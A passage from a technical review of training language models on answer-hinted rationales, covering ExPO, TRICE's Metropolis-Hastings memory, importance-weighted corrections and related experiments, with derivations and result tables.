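The ExPO experiments differ in almost every way from those in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, where training on hinted rationales lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.2 points.

| | Hints helped (ExPO) | Hints did harm (Qwen3-8B and others) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Reasoning models with 1.7 to 14 billion |
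| Room to improve | Large on levels 4 and 5 | Small for most models |
| Training | DPO, or GRPO plus a hinted term | Fine-tuning only |
| Alternative to the hint | Expert solutions, or no added rationale | The model's own correct answer-blind rationales |
| Test problems | From the same dataset as the training problems | From other datasets |

The findings conflict partly because the experiments compare hinted rationales with different alternatives. The main experiment showing harm used only problems that the model had also solved without a hint, so a better rationale was always available. ExPO is meant for problems where one usually isn't available. Hinted rationales can be worse than correct answer-blind ones but still better than none. The results for the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fit that order, although its starting score is doubtful.

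This can't be the whole explanation, because hints also did harm when the failed problems would otherwise have been left out of training. In the reconstruction of STaR, adding hinted rationales for those problems lowered both models' scores on MATH-500. Hints might still have helped on problems like the failed ones while lowering the overall scores.

Expert solutions also ranked differently than in ExPO. Qwen3-8B scored 90.8 after training on the reference responses in its training corpus, compared with 78.9 after training on hinted rationales. But the reference-response run used the whole corpus, including subjects other than mathematics, so it isn't a direct test of the ExPO ranking.

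Model strength seems to be only a partial cause. Across the eight models in the harm study, those with higher initial accuracy tended to lose more from hints (correlation 0.76). But even after controlling for initial accuracy, the loss still correlated with the rise in the answer-first rate (partial correlation 0.91). A weak model that opened with the answer whenever it saw one would therefore also be at risk. Zhou and colleagues don't report the answer-first rate for their models, but anyone could measure it from their published hinted rationales for MATH.

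How a model reasons before training may matter more than how accurate it is. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* tested training a model to match a copy of itself that had seen the solution. The DeepSeek model, which writes long rationales full of doubt and checking, lost about 40% on the 2024 AIME. Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode turned off writes much shorter rationales, and its score on the same test fell only from 25% to 23%. Training that suppresses doubt can do little harm to a model that rarely expresses it, and the ExPO models are ordinary chat models without a thinking mode. This doesn't explain why such a model would improve, though, and in the same experiment GRPO improved the non-thinking model much faster than training toward the solution-guided copy did.

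That paper also links the effect to the range of problems. Training toward a guided copy worked well in chemistry, where the training and test questions share the same six main types. In mathematics, with up to 128 training problems, it quickly raised scores on those problems while shortening responses up to eightfold. With 512 problems it fell behind GRPO, and on new benchmarks it did worse than the untrained model at every training-set size. ExPO's test problems come from the same datasets as its training problems, so a loss on unfamiliar problems could have gone unnoticed.

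Reinforcement learning might also limit the harm from hinted rationales. Suppose the hinted term teaches the model to state an answer before working it out. On questions where some answer-blind attempts succeed, these premature guesses will usually be wrong, and GRPO will make them less likely. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of hinted rationales lacks this correction. The poor results with β = 0.5 fit this explanation, but no experiment compares the same hinted rationales with and without the reinforcement learning term. ExP-DPO has no reward for correct answers.

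Prompt wording probably doesn't explain the benefit. Zhou and colleagues describe the model's task as explaining a known answer, which is closer to the harmful instruction to write toward the answer than to the nearly harmless neutral instructions. A neutral prompt might even have improved their results.

The data best support two explanations: hints help more when the model has no correct rationales of its own, and they do less harm to models that write short, confident rationales. The correction from reinforcement learning is plausible but untested. The theory about likely samples adds little, because correct rationales written without seeing the answer fit it at least as well as hinted ones do.

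The most informative missing experiment would run a version of ExP-GRPO with correct answer-blind rationales in place of the hinted ones. Questions with a success rate around 0.001 would need about a thousand attempts per rationale, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a few hundred questions. The hinted and answer-blind versions would use the same number of rationales, another version would add none, and all versions would use the same questions and the same β. If the answer-blind version performed better, the benefit would come from having any correct rationale for a hard question, and hints would be a substitute that takes less compute. If the two performed equally well, the proposal bias would matter little in this setting.

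Running the same versions with fine-tuning alone would show whether reinforcement learning limits the harm. Repeating them with a reasoning model would separate that effect from the effect of model type. The test would need new problems at each difficulty level, including some from outside the training dataset, and a carefully measured score for the untrained model.

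## Correction by Markov chain Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling gives exact posterior samples, but on a hard question it very rarely finds one. Given a hint, the model nearly always produces a rationale, but from the wrong distribution. Phan and colleagues tried to combine the two methods in TRICE (Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization), which starts from hinted rationales and replaces each one when the model reaches the right answer without a hint.

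TRICE is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Such methods are used to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. They keep a current sample and repeatedly change it at random, under a rule that makes it follow the target distribution in the long run. TRICE runs a separate chain for each training question, in which the current sample is a stored rationale and the target is the posterior p(z|x,y).

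### One stored rationale per question

The model first fills the memory by writing one rationale for each question under a "guide" prompt, which states the correct answer and then asks for step-by-step thinking. At each training step, the trainer picks a batch of questions, and the current model writes one new rationale for each without seeing the answer. The new rationale replaces the stored one only if it ends in the correct answer. The trainer then averages ∇ log p(z|x) over the stored rationales in the batch, skipping questions that still have no correct one, and takes a gradient step.

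Suppose the guide produced the nonsensical egg rationale (4 × 5 = 20, less the 1 egg left over). At each visit to the question, the model has a 15% chance of replacing it with the first sound rationale, a 4% chance of replacing it with the second, and a 1% chance of writing the nonsensical one again. In the remaining 80% of cases, the new attempt fails and the model trains on the stored nonsensical rationale again.

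### Where the acceptance rule comes from

"Replace if correct" is a special case of the Metropolis–Hastings rule. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler holds a current sample z, draws a candidate z̃ from a proposal r, and moves to the candidate with probability α. In an independence sampler, the kind TRICE uses, r does not depend on z. The target distribution stays unchanged if, for every pair, moves from z to z̃ are as frequent as moves back:

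p(z|x,y) r(z̃) α(z → z̃) = p(z̃|x,y) r(z) α(z̃ → z)

Define the weight w(z) = p(z|x,y)/r(z) and set

α(z → z̃) = min{1, w(z̃)/w(z)}

The left side then becomes r(z) r(z̃) min{w(z), w(z̃)}. Swapping z and z̃ leaves this expression the same, so the two sides are equal.

By Bayes' rule, w(z) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / [p(y|x) r(z)]. The marginal likelihood p(y|x), which nobody can compute exactly, is the same for both rationales and cancels from the ratio. TRICE proposes from the prior, r(z) = p(z|x), so the prior cancels as well:

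α(z → z̃) = min{1, p(y|x,z̃) / p(y|x,z)}

When the rationale determines the answer, each term in the ratio is either 0 or 1. A correct candidate therefore always replaces the stored rationale, and a wrong candidate never replaces a correct one. If both are wrong, the ratio is 0/0 and TRICE keeps the stored rationale. The choice makes no difference, because the question then contributes nothing to the gradient.

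The rule also applies to tasks such as summarization, where a rationale only makes the reference text more or less likely. If a candidate makes the reference text half as likely as the stored rationale does, it has a 50% chance of acceptance.

Phan and colleagues note that one can read the update as rejection sampling that falls back on an old sample when it fails. Every rationale that TRICE accepts is therefore an exact posterior sample from the model that wrote it, which gives a simple formula for the memory. Write p for p(y|x), hold the model fixed, and suppose the guide's rationale was correct. After t visits the stored rationale follows the distribution

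[1 − (1−p)^t] × posterior + (1−p)^t × filtered hinted proposal

After one visit, this is the same mixture that STaR would produce with random decoding and a hint that always works. STaR discards its rationales after each pass and generates new ones, so its mixture never improves for a fixed model. TRICE keeps successful rationales between visits, so the hinted share of its mixture shrinks with every visit.

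### How wrong rationales contribute

The basic version of TRICE learns nothing directly from a failed attempt. A second version subtracts a multiple of the new attempt's gradient, whether or not the attempt succeeded:

ĝ = ∇ log p(z′|x) − β ∇ log p(z̃|x)

Here z′ is the rationale in memory after the update and z̃ is the new attempt. The subtracted term is a control variate, a quantity with an average of zero that cancels some of the noise in an estimate. Its average is zero because probabilities always add up to one:

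Σ_z p(z|x) ∇ log p(z|x) = Σ_z ∇p(z|x) = ∇1 = 0

This works only if β doesn't depend on the attempt itself, so TRICE sets β to the acceptance rate among the other questions in the batch.

If the attempt succeeds, z′ and z̃ are the same text, and its gradient has weight 1 − β. If it fails, the stored rationale has weight +1 and the failed attempt has weight −β, so the update makes that attempt less likely. At β = 0.9, a success has a weight of only 0.1, while a failure contributes two terms with weights +1 and −0.9.

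The weights on the new attempt, 1 − β for a success and −β for a failure, are those of REINFORCE with a baseline, meaning an average reward subtracted from each reward. TRICE adds one thing, which is to train on the stored rationale whenever the new attempt fails. The expected update therefore splits in two:

∇p(y|x) + (1−p) × (average of ∇ log p(z|x) over stored rationales)

The first term is the gradient of expected accuracy. If the rationales stored in memory are posterior samples, the second term adds the rest of the log-likelihood gradient, because the weights on the two terms, p and 1−p, sum to 1. For a question with a success rate p of 0.001, the stored rationales receive 99.9% of the weight. The control variate does not change the average update, so it does not correct the bias from a hinted rationale in memory.

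Failures carry information because the average gradient over all attempts is zero. If g₊ is the average over correct attempts and g₋ the average over wrong ones, then p g₊ + (1−p) g₋ = 0, and

g₊ = −[(1−p)/p] g₋

Training on failures alone is possible in principle and works well when failures are rare. It is unworkable on hard questions, because dividing by p multiplies the variance by about 1/p², which is a million at p = 0.001.

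Phan and colleagues derive the best β under the assumption that the memory already holds posterior samples. For one component of the gradient, let v₊ be its variance over correct attempts and v its variance over all attempts. The variance of the estimate is

(1 − 2βp) v₊ + β² v

which is smallest at β = p v₊/v. As accuracy approaches 100%, this value approaches p, and the variance with β = p falls toward zero in proportion to 1 − p. But TRICE uses one batch-wide rate for questions of very different difficulty. If β is 0.8 because most of the batch is easy, the variance for a question with p = 0.001 is about v₊ + 0.64v, well above the v₊ it would have with no control variate. They tried tracking a separate rate for each question and found no practical advantage.

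### How long the hint lasts

The memory formula shows how quickly correct rationales sampled without the answer replace the hinted one. The table assumes a fixed success rate and a correct hinted rationale.

| Success rate without hint | Hint still stored after 10 visits | Hint still stored after 100 visits | Share of the first 100 updates that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 1% |
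| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 95% |

The correction is slowest on the questions that most need hints. At a success rate of 0.1, TRICE soon replaces the hinted rationale, but a few answer-blind samples would have solved that question anyway. At 0.001, TRICE fine-tunes on the same hinted rationale for most of training, whereas STaR at least samples a new one on each pass.

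In practice, success rates rise during training, so the hinted rationale is replaced in memory sooner, but its influence may persist. Success rates rise partly because the model trains on the hinted rationale itself. Take the earlier example, in which the model writes sound derivations with probability 0.080, lucky errors with 0.020 and answer-first rationales with 0.001. Suppose that training on a stored answer-first rationale raises the last probability to 0.050 and leaves the other two unchanged. A third of the model's correct answer-blind attempts now state the answer first. TRICE correctly accepts these attempts because they are exact samples from the current model's posterior, which training on the hinted rationale has already changed.

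On GSM8K, one of their two benchmarks, Phan and colleagues dropped the hint and filled the memory with answer-blind attempts, because starting from hinted rationales slowed convergence and worsened the final results. They suggest that seeing the answer sometimes leads the model to produce untrustworthy explanations. They make this remark in one sentence of an appendix and give no numbers, but it is an early sign of the harm that controlled experiments measured three years later. Because the GSM8K runs did not start from hinted rationales, TRICE's results there don't show how well a Markov chain removes the effect of a hint.

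### What if the hint were the proposal?

The slow correction comes from proposing without the answer. One could instead draw every candidate from the hinted guide, but then "accept if correct" would be the wrong rule, because the chain would settle on the filtered hinted distribution and stay there. With r(z) = q(z|x,y) and a correct stored rationale, a correct candidate needs the acceptance probability

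α(z → z̃) = min{1, [p(z̃|x) / q(z̃|x,y)] / [p(z|x) / q(z|x,y)]}

The trainer would have to score both texts with and without the answer in the prompt. The ratio p/q is the importance weight that STaR leaves out.

In the four-kinds example, p/q is 0.27 for a sound derivation (0.080/0.30), 0.20 for a lucky error and 0.002 for an answer-first rationale. A chain that holds an answer-first rationale therefore always accepts a sound derivation or a lucky error, while the move from a sound derivation back to an answer-first rationale has an acceptance probability of only 0.0075. The guide proposes a sound derivation or a lucky error 40% of the time, so the chance of leaving the answer-first rationale is 40% per visit, compared with 10% for answer-blind proposals. If the question is made a hundred times harder by dividing the prior probabilities of all the correct rationales by 100, the chance of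 leaving falls to 0.1% with answer-blind proposals but stays at 40% with hinted proposals, because the factor of 100 cancels from the ratio. This version thus solves TRICE's problem in a small example.

This correction works poorly for long rationales, because the logarithm of p/q sums small differences over many tokens. If each of 2,000 tokens contributes an independent difference with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 4.5. A stored rationale one standard deviation above the typical candidate then has 87 times its weight, so the chain would accept that candidate about once in 87 tries. The chain therefore gets stuck on whichever rationale happens to have a high weight.

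*On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reviews when such samplers work. The distance to the target shrinks geometrically only if the weights have an upper bound. Capping the length of rationales guarantees a bound as long as the guide can produce every correct rationale, but the bound may be extremely large. If half of the candidates were drawn from the prior and half from the guide, with that mixture used as r, no weight could be more than twice what it is under the prior alone.

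A result from another application suggests how fast the required number of candidates can grow. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, use an independence sampler to combine several language models when they generate text. In a family of examples made of repeated short segments, the number of candidates needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the length of the response. A better selection rule can't avoid this, because it can only select from texts the proposal has produced.

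They also prove that, for any fixed number of candidates, the chain's output is at least as close to the target as a single candidate picked with probability proportional to its importance weight. A trainer who wants one rationale per question should therefore prefer the chain. For averages over many samples, however, Deligiannidis and colleagues point out that importance weighting eventually has the lower variance.

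### The experiments of 2023

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, with prompt tuning, which trains only a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vectors start as the encoding of a few worked examples. In most runs the model wrote the reasoning in those examples, which the paper calls bootstrapping. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out questions with greedy decoding, and the share of training questions with a valid (correct-answer) rationale at the end of training.

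| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | Valid rationale | GSM8K | Valid rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 91.6 | 53.5 | 80.2 |
| Rejection sampling, 4 attempts | 64.6 | – | 77.9 | – |
| TRICE, basic | 67.8 | 98.7 | 72.8 | 98.9 |
| TRICE, control variate | 72.8 | 98.8 | 74.7 | 98.8 |
| TRICE, control variate, human-written examples | 76.7 | 98.6 | 77.7 | 98.4 |
| Tuning on human-written rationales | – | – | 58.6 | – |
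| Tuning to answer without a rationale | 70.4 | – | 19.4 | – |

On GSM8K, rejection sampling beat TRICE by 3.2 points, or about 42 test questions, when both were bootstrapped. It also did slightly better than the version of TRICE with human-written examples. With majority voting over 40 samples, its lead over bootstrapped TRICE was 4.7 points. According to the paper's discussion, TRICE outperforms rejection sampling on both benchmarks, but this is wrong for GSM8K by the paper's own numbers. The preprint and the published proceedings contain the same table and sentence.

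TRICE's advantage over rejection sampling on GSM8K was that it reached high training accuracy in fewer steps. Rejection sampling drew four attempts per question and used batches a quarter of the size, to equalize the compute per step. It also ran at a tenth of TRICE's learning rate, because higher rates made it worse or unstable. The difference in speed is therefore not due to the sampling scheme alone. On BIG-Bench Hard, rejection sampling had to use TRICE's learning rate, the same value that had made it unstable on GSM8K, which may have hurt its performance.

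TRICE with the control variate beat rejection sampling on 20 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and tied on two. Two tasks account for over 40% of the average gain. On "web of lies", which asks whether the last person in a chain of claims is telling the truth, TRICE scored 99 and rejection sampling 48. On identifying geometric shapes, the scores were 92 and 48. A model tuned to answer without a rationale scored 70.4 on average, above STaR, rejection sampling and basic TRICE.

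A memory makes most sense on tasks like these, which have few training questions and very low success rates on some of them. When a question's success rate p is 0.5, four attempts include at least one success 94% of the time, so rejection sampling loses little and all its samples are fresh. At p = 0.01, four attempts include a success only 4% of the time, so rejection sampling usually has nothing to train on, while TRICE trains on its stored rationale at every visit.

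The 21-point gap on GSM8K makes the comparison with STaR look more informative than it is. STaR restarts tuning on each pass and had at most 200 updates per pass, while TRICE had 5,000 consecutive updates on GSM8K. The shares of valid rationales aren't comparable either, because TRICE's memory keeps any rationale that was ever correct, while STaR has to produce a correct one again on each pass. On BIG-Bench Hard, the rationales TRICE keeps include the hinted one it started with.

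TRICE can hold valid rationales in memory for most of a task's training questions while the model learns almost nothing that carries over to new ones. On multi-step arithmetic, bootstrapped TRICE answered 2% of the test questions correctly. The average share of valid rationales over the 27 tasks was 98.8%, so even if every missing one belonged to this task, about two thirds of its training questions must have had a valid rationale. These rationales most likely came from hints, since each question got only about 107 visits and the model rarely solved such problems unaided. Memorizing the training questions could also produce this pattern. With human-written starting examples, accuracy on this task was 59%.

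Phan and colleagues did not formally assess the reasoning, but they print some correct answers with bad rationales. In one problem, loquats are the cheapest of three fruits and plums cost less than apples, so plums are the second most expensive. The tuned model picked that option after writing that apples cost less than loquats. Such cases were much rarer on GSM8K, where the model can't easily guess the right number. Phan and colleagues also caution that TRICE might behave differently on smaller or larger models, or with other kinds of fine-tuning.

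### Whether anyone took it up

Later work adopted the hidden-variable view of rationales much more readily than the Markov chain. No work published since 2023 appears to train a model on rationales that a Markov chain sampled given the correct answer. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) uses the same expectation-maximization setup but approximates the posterior by rejection sampling. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (2025) extends STaR to workflows with several model calls and describes it as Monte Carlo expectation-maximization, with independent samples in place of a chain. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) has the model infer the hidden thoughts behind ordinary text and uses Monte Carlo sampling to improve on its first guesses. Korman instead trains a rationale generator.

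The reasons are probably practical. GRPO and similar methods sample a group of attempts at each question, which already yields fresh correct samples on most questions, and they also train on the wrong attempts. A memory of earlier rationales helps only on questions where every attempt fails, and for those the stored rationale is either missing or hinted.

Markov chains over reasoning text returned in 2025, for use at test time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution, which makes likely texts even more likely. It needs no training, and it doesn't use a known answer, so it does not target the posterior over rationales. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that this method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks but was too slow to deploy, and replaces the chain with a method 7 to 40 times faster. *Reasoning with Sampling: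 Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) keeps the chain and rewrites the text from points where the reasoning could branch.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a less favorable result. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 10.0% with the chain, the same as with standard sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. The share of responses with no final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

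These methods rewrite part of the current text instead of starting over, which could help with training because a chain could keep the good first half of a rationale. Suppose the sampler picks a cut point at random in a correct rationale and the answer-blind model writes a new ending. The model's probabilities cancel in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio, as they do in TRICE, leaving only the number of possible cut points. The sampler should accept a correct candidate with probability min{1, n/ñ}, where n is the number of cut points in the old text and ñ the number in the new one.

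Such a chain would work poorly if it started from a hinted rationale. If the stored rationale opens with the answer, every cut after the opening leaves the answer in place, and nearly every new ending will pass the filter. The chain would accept many changes without correcting this flaw.

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) does something similar without the correction. If a greedy attempt fails, its method, DART, selects a step in the reasoning, samples varied alternatives to it, completes each one and keeps those that reach the reference answer. The evaluations counted a problem as solved if the greedy attempt or any of 32 samples was right. By this measure, models trained on the kept rationales scored highest in five of six evaluations, by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary sampling. The paper acknowledges that resampling shifts the distribution of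 rationales, but argues that this is acceptable because its training objective does not require samples from the model's own distribution.

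## Correction by importance weights

The hinted version of the Markov chain accepts or rejects a rationale according to the ratio p(z|x)/q(z|x,y). Without a chain, a trainer can keep every hinted rationale and use this ratio to weight its gradient. This is the off-policy correction that Zelikman and colleagues mentioned in 2022 but left out of STaR. It is exact with unlimited samples and works reasonably well on short texts. On long rationales, the weights become so uneven that some methods alter them, which can remove the correction.

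### From hinted samples back to the posterior

Suppose a trainer wants the posterior average of some quantity f(z), such as ∇ log p(z|x), but has samples only from the proposal q. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

Σ_z p(z|x,y) f(z) = Σ_z q(z|x,y) [p(z|x,y) / q(z|x,y)] f(z)

The right side is an average over hinted samples, with the bracket as a weight. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals w(z)/p(y|x), where

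w(z) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z|x,y)

Setting f(z) = 1 shows that the expected value of w over hinted samples is p(y|x). The derivation assumes that the hinted model can produce every rationale with nonzero posterior probability.

Here are the weights for 1,000 hinted rationales in the example with four kinds:

| Kind of rationale | Number | Weight w | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 300 | 0.267 | 80 | 79% |
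| Lucky error | 100 | 0.200 | 20 | 20% |
| Answer first | 500 | 0.002 | 1 | 1% |
| Wrong answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The shares match the posterior. Dividing the total weight, 101, by 1,000 gives the marginal likelihood, 0.101. Answer-first rationales make up half of the samples but get 1% of the weight.

### Self-normalized weights and the multi-sample bound

With the raw weights, the average gradient is that of expected accuracy. To get the gradient of log p(y|x) instead, the trainer has to divide by p(y|x), which is unknown. The usual solution is to draw K rationales for the question and divide each weight by their sum:

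w̃_k = w_k / (w_1 + … + w_K)

These self-normalized weights add up to 1 for every question, however rarely the model would solve it unaided.

Self-normalizing the weights introduces a bias when K, the number of hinted rationales per question, is small. When K is 1, the rationale always gets a weight of 1, however unlikely the model was to write it without the hint. STaR draws only one hinted rationale per question, so adding self-normalized weights would change nothing unless it also drew more.

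Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, worked out what such an update optimizes. They were fitting neural networks with continuous hidden variables, but the result carries over to text. Define

L_K = E[log((w_1 + … + w_K)/K)]

where the average E runs over sets of K samples from the proposal. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a log is at most the log of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average weight is p(y|x), so L_K ≤ log p(y|x). With K = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. Burda and colleagues prove that L_K never falls as K grows, and that it converges to log p(y|x) if the weights have an upper limit. With the proposal held fixed, the gradient of L_K is the average of Σ_k w̃_k ∇ log p(z_k,y|x). The self-normalized update is therefore biased for log p(y|x) but exact for a lower bound on it.

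The next table applies this to the example, using only hinted rationales that pass the correctness filter.

| Hinted rationales per question, K | Answer-first share of the training weight | L_K | Equivalent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 31% | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 11% | −2.7 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2.3% | −2.4 | 9.0% |
| Unlimited | 1.0% | −2.3 | 10.1% |

Sampling eight rationales removes most of the bias. A single sound derivation or lucky error among them takes nearly all the weight from the answer-first ones, and all eight are answer-first less than 1% of the time. Similarly, Burda and colleagues suggest that a proposal may be good enough even if only a fifth of its samples land where the posterior is high.

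They also describe a version that scores all K samples but trains on just one, picked with probability w̃_k. Scoring takes much less computation than computing gradients, so for large K this saves about two thirds of the computation, but the updates are noisier. For rationales, it also produces an ordinary fine-tuning dataset with one rationale per question. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) interprets the multi-sample bound as the standard bound for a more complex proposal, the one that sampling and reweighting create together.

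### Why long rationales defeat the weights

The four-kinds example overstates how well the method works because it ignores wording. A hint slightly changes the probability of every token, even in choices between "so" and "therefore". Over a long text these changes multiply, as they did in the hinted Markov chain.

The effective share of samples, (average w)² / (average w²), is a standard measure of how much unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. It is 100% if all the weights are equal and falls toward zero as the weight concentrates on a few samples. In the example it is 40%. If log w follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective share is e^(−σ²). Like the last section, the table assumes that each token contributes an independent difference to log w, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

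| Length in tokens | σ | Effective share | Hinted rationales per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 3 |
| 400 | 2 | 2% | 55 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.01% | 8,100 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.0000002% | about 500 million |

Token differences in real text are neither normal nor independent, so these estimates are rough. But Qwen3-8B's hinted rationales in the distillation experiments were typically several thousand tokens long.

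Self-normalization hides the problem because the weights still add up to 1. With eight long rationales, one typically gets nearly all the weight. The choice is partly arbitrary, but it favors the text that the hint changed least. In the example, a sound derivation has 133 times the weight of an answer-first rationale, a gap of 4.9 nats. If both texts were 2,000 tokens long and wording added independent noise with σ = 4.5 to each log-weight, the sound derivation would still get the larger weight about 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to help choose between two texts, but the procedure is still far from sampling the posterior.

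Burda and colleagues point out that their bound avoids the notoriously high variance of importance weighting because it takes the logarithm of an average. Taking the logarithm keeps the estimate of L_K stable, but it doesn't bring L_K close to log p(y|x) when the proposal is poor and K is small.

### Reweighted wake-sleep, or how to learn to write nothing

Phan and colleagues tried these weights before they settled on a Markov chain. They used reweighted wake-sleep, which samples several rationales from a guide given the answer, weights them, and fine-tunes both the model and the guide on the weighted rationales. In some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty.

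They offer what they call a partial explanation, based on the product of token ratios. Under the guide, each token's ratio averages 1, but its logarithm averages less than zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, the average logarithm is about −0.005. A typical 200-token rationale then has a ratio of e^(−1) and a typical 2,000-token one e^(−10), which is 8,100 times smaller. In theory, rare long rationales with enormous weights bring the average ratio back to 1, but a small sample hardly ever contains one. Short rationales therefore receive most of the weight, both networks learn to write shorter ones, and the cycle repeats.

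Phan and colleagues could sometimes prevent this with careful initialization and learning-rate tuning, but the guide then learned to imitate the answer-blind model almost to the end of the rationale and insert the correct answer whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, the guide diverged from the answer-blind model by an average of 0.61 nats before the final-answer part and 42.5 nats within it.

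A rationale that pastes the hinted answer passes the correctness filter. Its importance weight is lower by 42.5 nats, a factor of more than 10^18, but self-normalized weights only compare rationales within one sample. If one rationale in the sample derives the right answer instead of pasting it, that rationale gets virtually all the weight, and the method does no more than rejection sampling would. If none does, the weights of the pasted answers still add up to 1 and the model trains on them. Such a guide therefore doesn't help on the hard questions for which the hint was introduced.

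### Averaging the ratio over tokens

Zhou and colleagues also use the multi-sample bound, in a variational method that starts from a hinted copy of the reasoning model. Because their rationales can be thousands of tokens long, they replace the ratio p(z|x)/q(z|x,y) with its geometric mean per token, (p/q)^(1/n) for a rationale of n tokens. They say this lowers the variance but introduces some bias.

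The amount of bias depends on the length of the rationales. Suppose every rationale in the example has 500 tokens. The geometric mean then changes the ratio for a sound derivation from 0.267 to 0.997, and the ratio for an answer-first rationale from 0.002 to 0.988. With many samples, these weights reduce the answer-first share of the filtered hinted rationales only from 55.6% to 55.3%, while the full weights would reduce it to 1%. The geometric mean removes the variance by making the weights almost equal, which also removes nearly all of the correction.

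The other factor in their weight, p(y|x,z), can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the rationale doesn't fully determine the answer in their setup. They estimate it by sampling several answers after each rationale and counting the correct ones. Using the model's probability of the reference answer instead would be exact if the answer could be written in only one way. They show that when the answer has many correct forms ("1/2", "0.5", "one half"), counting has the lower worst-case variance if p(y|x,z) is at least one divided by the number of forms. This factor gives more weight to rationales that lead reliably to the answer, as answer-first rationales do, so any real correction in their method has to come from training the proposal rather than from the weights.

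### Where the full weights have worked

Two projects keep the whole-text ratio and report gains. Both use fairly short reasoning, and in both the model learned its answer-blind and hinted distributions from the same texts, which probably keeps differences in wording small.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* applies the weights to pretraining, where the "answer" is a passage of ordinary text and the rationale is the unwritten thinking behind it. Its method, BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts), splits documents into passages of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts for a small starting set. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then trains on these pairs, with a coin flip deciding whether the thought or the passage comes first. It learns p, the joint probability of thought and passage, from the thought-first examples, and q, the probability of a thought given the passage,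 from the passage-first examples. Markers in the text indicate the order.

The trained model then writes four thoughts for each passage in a larger corpus, computes the weight of each, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. A new model trains on the result, and the cycle repeats. The full weight discourages thoughts that quote the passage in advance. Such a thought makes the passage very likely, but is itself unlikely under a model that hasn't seen the passage, so it gains little weight.

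Varying the number of candidate thoughts per passage isolates the effect of the weights, because the model always trains on one thought per passage. With one candidate there is no correction, and increasing the number to two, four and eight steadily improved both the likelihood bound and accuracy on MATH. Accuracy on MATH kept rising for three rounds of the cycle, or four when the evaluation included fine-tuning on the task, and was higher than that of models trained on the raw text with the same amount of compute. With worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell over the rounds, but this decline disappeared after fine-tuning.

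Thoughts written with the passage in view were useful even without importance weights. In a separate experiment, TinyLlama reached 25.4% on MATH after training on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, compared with 11.2% after training on the same number of tokens of unrepeated raw text. Part of that gain is distillation, because GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama. The work covers only one small model and mostly mathematical text.

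The second project, *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026), concerns robots and starts from recordings of expert actions. A general-purpose model describes each situation under several headings, such as the plan, the visible objects and the next movement. The method, R&B-EnCoRe, omits headings at random to create varied rationales, and trains one model to write them both with and without the expert's action as input. It then samples rationales given the action, picks one by its full weight and retrains the original model on the selection.

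| Test | No reasoning | All headings | Random headings | Chosen by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot arm, success rate | 75.9% | 78.6% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Driving, average collision rate | – | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.30% |

The column for random headings is the most informative comparison, because those rationales come from the same source but were not selected. In driving, collisions became rarer as the number of candidates grew to about 16, with little gain beyond that. For legged and wheeled robots, selection raised a navigation score from 19.6 with all headings to 39.4, on a scale where 0 is a straight line and 100 is the expert's path.

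Ganai and colleagues credit the weights with removing distracting information. The list of visible objects appeared in 80% of the candidate rationales for the robot arm but in only about 20% of the selected ones. They prove that the ratio of average weights with and without a heading measures how much the heading helps to predict the expert's action. But Phan and colleagues found that in small samples the weights also favor short texts. The trained model's rationales for the robot arm were half as long as those with all headings (129 tokens instead of 257). Long rationales also slowed generation on a physical robot, which made the gripper drop things. A comparison with random rationales of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right information.

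Ganai and colleagues tested an irrelevant heading, a subjective description of the weather, in the navigation task. The weights reduced its frequency from 50% to 36.7%, the lowest of any heading, so they distinguish relevant headings from irrelevant ones, though not very sharply. If no heading helps, Ganai and colleagues expect the method to converge on an empty rationale. That is reasonable for a robot, but Phan and colleagues saw the same convergence on problems that needed reasoning.

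### LeAct keeps half of the weight

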